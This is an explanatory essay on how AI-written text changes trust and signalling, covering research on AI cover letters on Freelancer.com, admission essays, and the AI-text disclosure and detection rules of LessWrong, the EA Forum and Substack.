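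Using AI lowered readers' opinions of the writer more for messages to other people, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, than for descriptive texts such as an encyclopaedia entry. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings for caring and likability each fell by about half a point more, and ratings for trustworthiness by a third of a point more. Ratings for competence, however, fell less for messages than for descriptive texts. Readers who knew more about AI tended to be more lenient.

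The experiment could exaggerate the effect, because asking people to rate an author again straight after a revelation invites them to change their minds. It could also understate the effect, since the authors were fictional strangers and nobody had deceived the readers over months or years.

Readers can lose trust in a sender just by suspecting that AI wrote the text. Khadpe and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and others in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they suspected that AI had written the hosts' profiles. Some of the 22 people Ante interviewed about receiving AI messages had started testing their matches, for example by including a typo or slang to see whether the other person would copy it. According to Blockchain Research Lab, this habit made it harder to trust anyone, including people who simply wrote well.

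When recipients discover that a sender hid their use of AI, they often object to the deception as much as to the AI. Wang and Luppi describe a woman who learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The most popular reply to her post said that the lying would be the dealbreaker. She could no longer give him the same credit for the cards, and the secrecy was itself a reason to think worse of him.

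Discovery doesn't always end badly. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but this led to some difficult conversations, and she decided that his using it showed he cared. Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in the collection, but this is weak evidence of how couples usually react. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and people whose partners never found out, or didn't mind, have much less reason to post about it.

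## Cover letters on Freelancer.com: when effort stops being a signal

An employer choosing between strangers has little evidence about them, so a careful application can count for a lot. It works as a signal because it takes effort, and a language model removes most of that effort. Two groups of economists have studied what happened when a large job platform gave applicants a button that writes their cover letters. Both found that employers came to care much less about how well a letter fitted the job. It is less clear whether employers then hired worse people.

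### Why a tailored letter tells an employer something

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in 1973. He was writing about education, but the same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose Leila and Marc both want a job repairing an online shop's checkout page, and the job is worth $200 to either of them. A letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chances by 10 percentage points, so it is worth $20. Leila has repaired similar pages before, so she can guess the problem from the job post and explain it in ten minutes. Marc would need an hour because he would have to read up on the software first. Both value their time at $30 an hour.

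| | Leila | Marc |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a tailored letter | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of writing it alone | $5 | $30 |
| Net result of writing it alone | gains $15 | loses $10 |
| Net result if a model writes it for nothing | gains $20 | gains $20 |

Without a model, only Leila writes the letter, so the employer can infer that whoever sent one is the better choice. Marc could write one too, but it isn't worth his while. The signal works as long as the benefit lies between the two costs:

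$$c_{\text{Leila}} < \text{benefit} < c_{\text{Marc}}$$

When the cost of a tailored letter falls to zero, Leila and Marc both send one, and the employer can't tell from the letters which applicant knows the software. Once employers realise this, they stop favouring tailored letters and the $20 benefit disappears. The letters would also be uninformative if a model cut the cost only to $1 for Leila and $6 for Marc. Writing one would still be easier for her, but both would do it, since both costs are below the $20 benefit.

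The effort a letter takes also has to depend on something the employer cares about. If Marc could pay a friend $10 to write it, he would, and the letter would show only that he had $10 to spare.

### What employers paid for tailoring

On Freelancer.com, employers post one-off jobs such as building a website, and freelancers around the world bid for them. A bid consists of a price and a short written proposal, which serves as the cover letter. Employers also see each applicant's country, ratings and past reviews. They receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

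In April 2023 the platform launched the AI Bid Writer. With one click, it turns the job post and the freelancer's profile into a proposal, which the freelancer can edit or send unchanged. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure tailoring, they had a language model from Meta answer nine questions about each proposal. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and the job-specific answers counted double. A proposal lost all its job-specific points if it was more than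 96% identical to another one by the same freelancer. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less (the average bid was $149). Employers paid no significant premium for general quality alone, which suggests they weren't just rewarding good prose.

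Employers had reason to value tailoring. The same freelancer's proposals scored higher for tailoring when they took longer, and freelancers who had spent longer on their application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert estimate that doubling this time was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in that likelihood. The effort involved was small, as freelancers sent their proposal an average of a minute and a half after first opening the job post.

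By the spring of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the fall per point on the scale was steeper, from about $9 to about $3. The wider spread also means that employers didn't lose interest simply because all the proposals looked equally tailored. Proposals still differed, but employers could no longer learn much about the applicants from the differences.

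Proposals from the platform's own tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that took longer scored lower, so a very high score could mean that the freelancer had sent the tool's output without editing it. A high score no longer predicted a five-star job, although time spent on the application, which employers cannot see, still did so almost as strongly as before.

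### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert's most quoted result, that the best freelancers lose work to the worst, comes from a simulation, not from counting who got hired. They built a model of the market in which freelancers choose a price and how much effort to put into a proposal, and employers choose whom to hire. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals so that employers could judge applicants only by price, reputation, country and how soon they applied.

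In the simulated market, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and the other visible characteristics helped employers little, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able freelancers also tended to need higher pay, and without proposals they couldn't show employers why they were worth it. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for freelancers who were both very able and expensive.

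The Tuck article calls this an "alarmingly dystopian race-to-the-bottom", which seems too strong given the simulation's other results. Average pay fell by 5%, and freelancers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were very slightly better off, because the lower prices made up for the weaker workers. The total loss was about 1%.

The simulation also depends on assumptions that may exaggerate the damage to able freelancers. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from freelancers' bids and the effort they put into applying, so a brilliant programmer who writes hasty applications may count as a poor one. The simulated employers can't respond by setting a test or asking more questions, as real employers can. In 2024, real employers also still gave tailored proposals some weight.

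### What happened after the tool arrived

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looks more closely at the months around the launch. Its latest version, from November 2026, covers 5.8 million bids made between January and September 2023 on jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites.

They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between the letter and the job post, with rarer words counting for more. The score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical wording. This is a cruder test than Galdin and Silbert's because repeating the job post raises the score. For example, when one employer wanted a horizontally scrolling section on a WordPress site, a letter from the AI Bid Writer opened by restating the request almost word for word. It scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the launch.

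Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of access to the tool with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among freelancers who had access with the change among those who didn't. If the first group's scores rise by five points and the second group's by three, the estimated effect is two points. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. That average includes many letters written without the tool, and they estimate that using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations.

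OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model than its predecessor, only a month before the launch. The design therefore relies on the assumption that any difference in how GPT-4 affected the two groups had settled by then. The result for tailoring holds even under fairly large departures from this kind of assumption. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from an employer, by 5.2%, but that result does not hold under departures that large. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) presented it as a finding in the abstract of an earlier version and now call it only suggestive.

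The paper's main result is that, after the launch, the link between a letter's tailoring and its chance of a callback from employers weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Unlike the effect on tailoring, the 52% figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison of all bids, so GPT-4 and other changes that spring may have contributed to it.

The link weakened by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some people in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. But if employers can't tell which letters a person wrote, they have to discount all of them, so freelancers who still wrote their own probably lost some credit too. In the terms used for apologies, all the letters had become less diagnostic.

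Employers who had hired on the platform in the months before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for those who hadn't. Employers also relied more on work history. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, though its link with final offers hardly changed.

Yet across the market as a whole, Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. Bids and pay also stayed level.

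### How both studies can be right

The drop in the value of letters is compatible with the lack of any effect on hiring or pay. Cui and colleagues measured how many jobs were filled and at what price, while Galdin and Silbert's simulation is mainly about who gets hired. Even with no proposals at all, their simulated hiring rate falls only from 40.9% to 40.2% of posted jobs. A flat hiring rate is therefore roughly consistent with their model, and it doesn't measure whether the people hired were as good as before.

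Pay is a better test, because the simulation predicts that it will fall by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no comparable fall, but tailoring had lost only about half its influence on callbacks in the market they observed, and they followed it for only five months after the launch. Their baseline period also began after ChatGPT's release, when tailoring had already started to lose value. Over the longer period, Galdin and Silbert recorded a fall in the average winning bid from $113 to $108. This is close to the simulated drop, but it could have other causes, such as AI making the coding work cheaper.

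Both studies find that employers shifted toward work history. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. The studies disagree more about how well work history can replace the cover letter. Cui and colleagues think the shift may explain why hiring held steady, but in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, reputation is a poor guide to ability.

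Neither study establishes whether employers now hire less able people. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, the share of awarded jobs that freelancers completed was 99% of what it was before ChatGPT. A big drop in ability would probably have lowered that share more, unless AI was also helping weaker programmers finish the work.

### Freelancers who spent longer on the draft

Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI Bid Writer's letters within a minute of clicking the button. About 5% of the letters took five minutes or longer. Freelancers whose earlier letters had been better tailored tended to spend more time on the draft.

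When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. That increase is two-thirds of the average chance of winning with a letter from the tool, which was only 0.44% with dozens of applicants for each job.

Cui and colleagues don't claim that the editing caused the extra offers. Freelancers may put more effort into jobs that suit them, which they would have been more likely to get anyway. They may also have spent some of the three minutes reading the job post or working out a price.

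Galdin and Silbert found that proposals written with the tool scored lower on tailoring when they took longer, which seems to point the other way. Both results would make sense if careful freelancers deleted text that restated the job post and added something the tool didn't know, such as a question about the employer's existing site. Those edits would lower the proposal's automatic tailoring score but make it more convincing to an employer. This is only a guess, because nobody has checked what the freelancers changed.

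### Skilled people who write badly, and newcomers

The best argument for giving everyone a tool like the AI Bid Writer is that writing letters and writing code are different skills. A good programmer with poor English may have been losing work to a worse programmer who wrote better letters, and the tool did help weaker letter writers most. But a generic letter can come from a skilled person who struggles with English or from someone who barely read the job post, and the tool improves the letter in either case.

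In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had 343 people write job applications or business pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which texts involved ChatGPT. Their errors were 4% to 9% higher for those texts on most of the measures, although the simplest measure, the average squared error, hardly changed.

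Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the non-experts', which made the experts easier to recognise. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms and can use them to steer the model even without fluent English. They ran the experiment in 2023. Today's models need less steering, so the experts' advantage may have shrunk.

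By Spence's argument, a model does the most damage to the signal when it helps Marc more than Leila. If Leila's only trouble was her English, a model can make her letter a better guide to her ability.

Cui and colleagues suggest that newcomers may be hurt more when employers rely on reviews, because a freelancer without any can no longer make up for this with an unusually thoughtful letter. They did not measure this effect. It could matter more outside freelance platforms, where first-time applicants often have no record of any kind.

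*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, studied applicants in that position. In the study, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know that some students had ChatGPT, rated that group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview students from the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions but not the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, which mattered more to the recruiters. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which was already dated in 2024.

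In a second experiment, the researchers told some of 401 recruiters which letters had been written with a model's help. These recruiters gave the best unaided letters higher ratings and were more willing to interview their writers. Strong writers could still benefit from effort if they had a way to prove it. The letter itself doesn't prove it, since recruiters who had to guess whether a model had helped did no better than chance.

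Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. This would help newcomers, as well as skilled people who write badly, but the employer would still have to choose which of the 60 applicants to try.

### University admission essays

American universities also ask applicants for an essay, but the essay was never a pure signal of effort or ability, because wealthier families can pay for coaching. A polished essay is then a bit like the letter Marc buys from a friend. A free model might make admissions fairer by giving everyone the same help.

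Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, tested this with 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024. They estimated how closely each essay's wording resembled GPT-4o's rather than that of essays written before ChatGPT. In the 2024 admissions round, signs of AI use rose among all applicants, and rose most among those too poor to pay the application fee. This is consistent with the idea that applicants use a model in place of a coach.

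But poorer applicants don't seem to have benefited. Applicants whose essays showed more signs of AI use had a lower predicted chance of admission, even among those with similar grades and test scores, and the gap was larger for poorer applicants.

One possible explanation is that admissions staff distrust polished writing more when it comes from someone they don't expect to have had help. Applicants who relied on a model may also have had less to say, or had nobody to tell them that the result was bland. The data are consistent with both explanations. The estimates of model use are also more reliable for trends across groups than for individual applicants, and the threshold for "high" use was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The university's admissions were changing for other reasons too, including the pandemic's effect on test requirements.

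There is some evidence that admission essays have become blander. *Impersonal Statements*, a study of more than 160,000 American admission essays, reports that applicants used a wider range of words after ChatGPT's release but expressed more similar ideas. An employer who can't learn much from a cover letter can still look at the applicant's past work. Admissions staff have grades and references, but they read the essay largely to distinguish between applicants with the same grades.

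## LessWrong's rules on AI text: whether a post is its author's testimony

Readers of a discussion forum can't check most of the claims in a post, so they rely on the author to believe them and to answer questions about them. This reliance makes the post testimony. LessWrong, a site for long essays about reasoning and AI, has used this idea to justify strict rules on text from language models. The idea gives authors a good reason to tell readers which words came from a model. It doesn't rule out a person vouching for a model's words, so the strictest parts of the rules also depend on the claim that authors are bad at judging when they can do so.

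### A minute for every 50 words

The rules began with *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024), in which the essayist Gwern proposed that nobody should post a model's text on LessWrong as an ordinary contribution until they had checked and improved it. Gwern proposed this because writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it.

LessWrong adopted a similar rule on 24 March 2025. It told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, which is enough time to read the text several times and make significant edits. Authors had to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand, avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and vouch for everything they posted. First-time authors couldn't use AI text at all. Unedited output could go in a labelled section, collapsed by default, as long as the post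 made sense without it.

The policy also required AI agents, programs that can read a web page and post to it on their own, to have a human co-author who would vouch for the post. The only exception was for an agent that had little-known information and believed, after careful thought, that this information would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

Moderators can judge a paragraph's style more easily than how long someone spent writing it. They later said that their ban on the typical AI style amounted to a ban on using models at all, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

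Some users had a lot to lose from such a ban. One, who relied on Claude to turn unusual thoughts into "normal speak", compared two of their own comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had one. Two comments are weak evidence, but the difference helps explain why this user didn't want to go back to writing alone.

### What counts as a model's text

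In March 2026, LessWrong replaced the style rule with a requirement to mark a model's text. Authors must put it in a block that shows the model's name, or in a folded section that contains nothing else. The table combines the policy's definitions with the moderators' answers to questions about them.

| How the text came about | Does the author have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
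| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it but reused whole phrases from a model | Yes, the policy no longer counts it as human-written |
| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No |
| A person wrote it, then made changes by hand after reading a model's comments | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No |
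| A person wrote it and used a term that a model had suggested | No |
| Computer code | No |

The policy defines "substantially" only in a footnote: "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, was more specific in the comments. He lets a model change scattered sentences in an unmarked text, but not rewrite several in a row or add paragraphs. He is also happy for a model to suggest moving a section.

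The second row is very strict if read literally. Someone who spends three hours reworking a model's draft has to mark the result, but not someone who writes a quick draft and has a model fix the commas. Treating the two differently has some justification, because people who edited a model's draft in Baumler and colleagues' experiment thought it sounded like them even though it stayed closer to the model's style.

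The site enforces the rule with a detector and automatically rejects posts whose unmarked text scores above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold when they introduced the new policy, and the site now treats established authors much like newcomers. Marked text doesn't trigger a rejection, but a newcomer whose first post is mostly marked text will probably fail the separate quality check on first posts.

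### TsviBT's argument, premise by premise

The moderators took much of their reasoning from an essay by another user of the site. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues in four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking behind the words at least as much as about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, a model's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. So a model's text can't do the job in communication that a person's text does.
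4. So people shouldn't share a model's text as if someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

The case for the first premise is that an assertion commits the speaker to more than the sentence states. Someone who asserts that a diet is dangerous implies that they believe it, that they have good reasons, that it matters to the discussion, and that they will say more if asked. Readers remember who turned out to be right about what and trust people accordingly. They can also ask which alternatives the author rejected and what the author is still unsure about.

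Readers may also need to trace a claim back to its source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol says Alice lies and Bob says she cheats. If Carol and Bob both heard this from Eve, David has only one witness. He can find this out by asking them. A model's text draws on many sources without identifying them, so a reader who sees the same claim in two generated posts can't tell whether anyone knows it to be true.

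The second premise is much more controversial. Commenters pointed out that models investigate questions, look things up and correct themselves. TsviBT replied that models have the kind of mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Neither side could settle this in a comment thread. The premise is also explicitly about 2025 models, so better models could make it false even if it was true then.

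The step from the third claim to the fourth is reasonable. If a model's text serves a different purpose from a person's, presenting it as a person's misleads people. But this only rules out unmarked text. To discourage people from posting a model's text at all, TsviBT adds a separate argument with three cases. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know enough to post it. If the author has investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

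The middle case is the weakest. Someone can spend a month investigating a question and still write unreadable English, especially if it is their third language. TsviBT would rather read their unpolished stream of consciousness, because an interesting thought is still there when it is clumsily expressed, but many readers would not get through the text.

### "Why are you so confident?"

The moderators think the fourth step holds without the second premise, because it is enough that someone other than the author produced the text. They ask what happens when a reader asks of a claim, "why are you so confident?", and the author rereads it and realizes that the model wrote it and that they aren't very confident after all.

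Suppose Petra writes that a sleeping pill "seemed to help in two small trials" and asks a model to tidy the paragraph. The model changes the claim to "reliably improves sleep". A reader asks how she knows this, but she doesn't know it. She would be in the same position if her brother had rewritten the paragraph, so it makes no difference whether the model has a mind. A commenter on TsviBT's essay wrote that the text is "not your testimony, regardless of whether or not it is 'testimony'".

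This version depends on three conditions. First, readers must treat the wording as a guide to what the author believes, which is plausible for an essay about a disputed question but less so for installation instructions. Second, editing must change that wording in ways that matter, as when Claude Haiku reversed a judgement while correcting one student's grammar. Third, the author must miss the change. The moderators say this happens very often, because the typical style of a model makes it hard for people to keep their attention on the text.

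The moderators' version is easier to defend than TsviBT's, but less follows from it. Under their version, Petra has no reason to mark a paragraph if she has checked every sentence and would defend each one.

### Identical texts and checked proofs

An obvious objection is that readers see only the text. It seems that the same paragraph should inform them equally well whether a person or a model wrote it.

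TsviBT denies this, and a little probability shows why. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then reads a sentence asserting it. How much the sentence should change the reader's mind depends on how often its source would produce it if the claim were true (*a*) and if it were false (*b*):

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{sentence}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then reads a sentence asserting it. If a careful author would write that sentence 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the reader should now be 90% confident. If a careless source would write the same sentence 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader should be only 60% confident.

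The calculation doesn't favour people over models, though, since a good model may be more reliable than a person on many factual questions. Readers need to know which one wrote the text. This is a reason to label AI text, but not to assume that it is worth less.

Some texts are equally valuable whoever wrote them. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One consists of a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. The other contains Vietnam War veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, collected by interviewing them in nursing homes. If a model wrote both posts, the number would be just as valuable because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless.

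Most posts contain some of each. The same commenter had been worried about a post that a user called Buck wrote with Claude Opus, which included first-person statements such as a recollection of spending a lot of time online as a teenager. Buck then published the draft he had written before using the model, and it contained, word for word, the two passages the commenter had picked out. So the post was honest on those points, but readers could tell only because they had the draft.

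LessWrong's rules partly reflect this difference. They exempt code, which readers can usually run to see whether it works. But a model-written proof in ordinary prose has to go in a block, even if every step is easy to check.

A bigger gap is that the rules let an author find an argument with a model's help and restate it in their own words, without understanding it or marking any of it as AI text. LessWrong's moderators featured an essay about solar storms whose author had used models for some of the research. Another user showed it to an expert, who thought the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator tentatively replied that the essay had more errors than he would have wanted, but that its main thesis was still fine and most of the complaints about the use of models in the research were misdirected. Even so, one commenter proposed that authors should be able to defend each claim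 without using a model, and this standard fits the testimony argument better than the official definitions do.

### Ghostwriters and borrowed words

Critics of the argument also point out that it applies to human ghostwriters. The moderators accept this and say it also applies to plagiarism, which they think is bad partly because it misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. A commenter on TsviBT's essay suggested that ghostwriting was never a problem on forums because ghostwriters cost much more than a few paragraphs from a model.

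But human ghostwriting also shows how someone else's words can become a person's own testimony. Lawyers often draft witness statements. The witness reads, corrects and signs the draft, and must then answer for it in court. People regard the statement as the witness's rather than the lawyer's. A person could plausibly make a model's draft their own testimony in the same way, at least in some cases.

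The 2025 rule accepted this, since it let authors use a model's text if they vouched for it. The 2026 rule mostly doesn't. The moderators kept the same philosophy but trusted authors' judgment less. One moderator wrote that he had been surprised by how bad people are at judging whether they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. He included authors with long and well-received records, although he thought they got it wrong less often than newcomers.

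The moderators have read far more of these posts than anyone else, so their impression deserves some weight. But they haven't published any figures, and they probably noticed the bad posts and may have missed those whose authors used a model well. A witness also has a strong reason to read a statement carefully before signing it, because lying in one is a crime, while a forum author risks only an awkward comment.

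### Dictated drafts

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally and often posts on LessWrong, raised a hard case for the new rule in the site's comment section. He said he often dictates a full rough draft, then gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He edits the result until he is happy with it. He asked whether the whole post now had to go in a block.

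As the policy was written, the answer seemed to be yes, and he thought this would be destructive. A model had helped substantially with several of his most popular posts. He wrote that readers would take a block to mean "LLM slop which you should ignore", and that if he had been forced to use one, he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested a tag showing how much a model had contributed on a scale.

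A moderator replied that a scale would achieve almost none of what the policy was for. Posts on LessWrong often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result. If a post is "50% AI written", readers can't tell whether the author was surprised or the model made it up. Nanda then proposed a statement that he stood by the content as much as if he had written every word, and said he would cut any false testimony the model had introduced. The moderator replied that people are bad at making that judgement, but offered a way round the rule, which was to message the moderators before publishing and ask them to check.

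Habryka then resolved most of the dispute. He said he hadn't thought about transcription when writing the policy and considered it a completely different use. A dictated post needs no block if the editing after transcription is light. Nanda said he would be fairly happy if the policy covered text "written or dictated by a human" and counted his process as light editing, and Habryka thought that was reasonable. Another moderator added that the result was fine if Nanda wasn't worried about a reader asking why he was so confident.

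So dictation counts as writing, which makes sense if the point of the rule is testimony. A person who talks through an argument from start to finish has made the assertions, and the model has worked as a translator. The exchange didn't settle how much "cleaning up" counts as light. One commenter used a model mostly to remove stutters. Nanda said that when he dictates, he rewords things, changes his mind, adds to earlier sections and leaves himself notes, and that the model helps with all of this. A model that has to decide which of two conflicting statements to keep is making a choice about content, even if it usually chooses correctly.

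The moderators also relied on how the posts read. Habryka didn't think any of the four posts Nanda had linked to read as slop, and all four scored zero on the site's detector. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Nanda gives the model samples of his own style, and in Epoch AI's tests detectors missed more machine text when the model had samples to imitate. A score of zero shows only that the text doesn't sound like a model, so readers would have to ask Nanda to find out whether he meant every sentence.

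### A moderator who wanted stricter rules

Raemon, another moderator, worried more than his colleagues about what generated text would do to the site. He also understood testimony differently. He thinks that by posting a sentence, an author vouches that it is interesting and adds something to a larger conversation, whether or not it states the author's opinion. False statements that begin with "I" were not his main concern. Petra could meet the moderators' test by defending every sentence of a generated essay, but she would fail Raemon's if the essay was dull.

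Raemon would have preferred to tell people, by default, not to let models write for them. He cited a post by a user called Justis, who conceded that letting a model write a little can be reasonable but thought that nearly everyone who believes they can do this well is mistaken. Raemon accepted methods like Nanda's, which begin and end with a lot of human work, especially if readers can't tell the difference. He also said he might change his mind once models write better.

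His main practical proposal was to make the blocks look like quotations, so that someone skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words. Some readers made this mistake with the announcement of the policy, which contained a long passage by Claude marked only by a heading, a small closing sign and a different typeface. Several thought that Claude had written just the first paragraph, and one was about to complain that the announcement broke its own rule.

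Habryka made the blocks subtle on purpose. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out who wrote a passage, but thought a more obtrusive design would discourage authors from using the blocks. The more visible a label is, the more it hurts an honest author who uses it. In experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI lost readers' trust. At least one commenter liked the blocks because they would help him identify authors to ignore.

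### Labels on the EA Forum and Substack

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. The site at first relied on authors' honesty. In May 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required authors to disclose generated text at the top of a post. Some readers objected that the first line of an essay should draw people in. Tremlett replied that a reader who learns halfway through that a model wrote the text may already have wasted a lot of time.

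The rule lasted less than two months. Some people disclosed when they didn't need to, for instance when they had only used a model for research. Others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been using Pangram, a commercial detector, to settle doubtful cases and found it remarkably accurate, so since 3 July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) has scanned every post and labelled some as "partly", "mostly" or almost "entirely" AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled.

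The false notes are some of the best evidence for LessWrong's view that a promise to stand by a text isn't enough. But they don't show that authors misjudge themselves, because some may have been lying.

Substack, a newsletter platform, followed on 21 July 2026 with a feature that lets readers scan a post with Pangram and see an estimate of the percentage that is AI text. In *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, McPhee (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Chris Best, sees the problem as a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get. Substack told 404 Media that scans don't affect how widely it distributes a post (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*).

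| | LessWrong | EA Forum | Substack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies AI text | The author, with a detector as a check | A detector | A detector, if a reader asks |
| What readers see | A block around the model's text | A label for the whole post | A percentage for the whole post |
| What happens to unmarked AI text | The site rejects posts above a threshold | The site adds the label | Nothing, beyond the score |
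| What an author can do | Ask the moderators for permission to skip the blocks | Check the draft first, or dispute the label | Check the draft first, turn scanning off, report an error or add a statement |

Only LessWrong's blocks show readers which sentences came from the model. Readers need this to know whose surprise or confidence they are reading about. However, the system relies on authors to mark the model's text correctly.

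Substack's percentage is the easiest to misread. According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter about the software industry, Pangram's co-founder, Max Spero, explained the day before the launch that the detector divides a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gives each a single verdict. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word segment, the whole segment can count as AI. If an 800-word post has four such segments and two of them each contain 50 words from a model, the score could be 50% even though the model wrote an eighth of the post.

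Authors on Substack can describe how they write in a statement called "How I make this". In one example Substack published, an author whose first language isn't English says that AI "shapes the prose, never the substance". Another author, Nate, dictates for 10 to 15 minutes, then works with a model until the text represents what he thinks. These statements are much like the one Nanda proposed. LessWrong's moderators would rather check for themselves than leave readers to decide whether to believe such statements, as Substack does.

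### Writers who roughen their own prose

Some writers say detectors have made them write worse. Hogan (2026) says in *What the AI inquisition means for writers* that she doesn't use AI for her writing. An editor told her that Pangram had flagged one of her essays as 20% AI and asked her to rewrite it. She lowered the score by making her sentences shorter and sloppier, which took the essay further from the style the website was paying her to match. She got a perfect human score on a later essay by adding typos.

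A Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima describes Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter who adds exclamation marks and phrases like "hey yo" to her posts. She finds it "icky" but thinks she has to do it to sound human. Others in the report do use AI and disguise it. Sean Chou, a technology entrepreneur, has a model draft his LinkedIn posts and then replaces its long dashes with pairs of short ones. If both groups make their prose messier, readers can't use messiness to tell whether a person wrote it. Replacing dashes may also do little to fool a detector like Pangram, which uses a very large number of signals, according to Tech Trenches.

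These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many writers do this. Pangram estimates that its tool wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media. Hogan reasonably asks what that rate means when the tool returns a percentage instead of a yes or no. A writer told that her text is "20% AI" has a problem with her editor even if Pangram wouldn't count the result as an error.

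The complaints matter for the testimony argument because they describe authors who meant every word and changed the words anyway. Monica Hebert, who is 70, objects as someone who does write with AI. She supplies the stories, rejects versions, changes the argument and rewrites the ending. In a passage quoted by Substack, she says that a detector can't show readers "who supplied the life". She is right, but readers can't tell from the text alone which details she supplied either, so they have to take her word for it.

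Spero's own case for detection is more about effort than testimony. In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), he says he sees no reason to read a newsletter that its author hasn't bothered to write. Hebert put effort into her posts, but they could still get a high score.

### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

Moderators write most of these rules, so it is useful to know what other people think. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people in the United States. Each person read one short description of a situation where someone had used AI to write, imagining themselves as either the reader or the writer, and said whether disclosure was necessary. The text was meant for evaluation (such as a job application), learning or entertainment. The descriptions also varied four features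 of how the writer had used AI, each either high or low:

- *Replaceability*: whether the writer could have produced something similar alone.
- *Effort*: how much work the writer put in.
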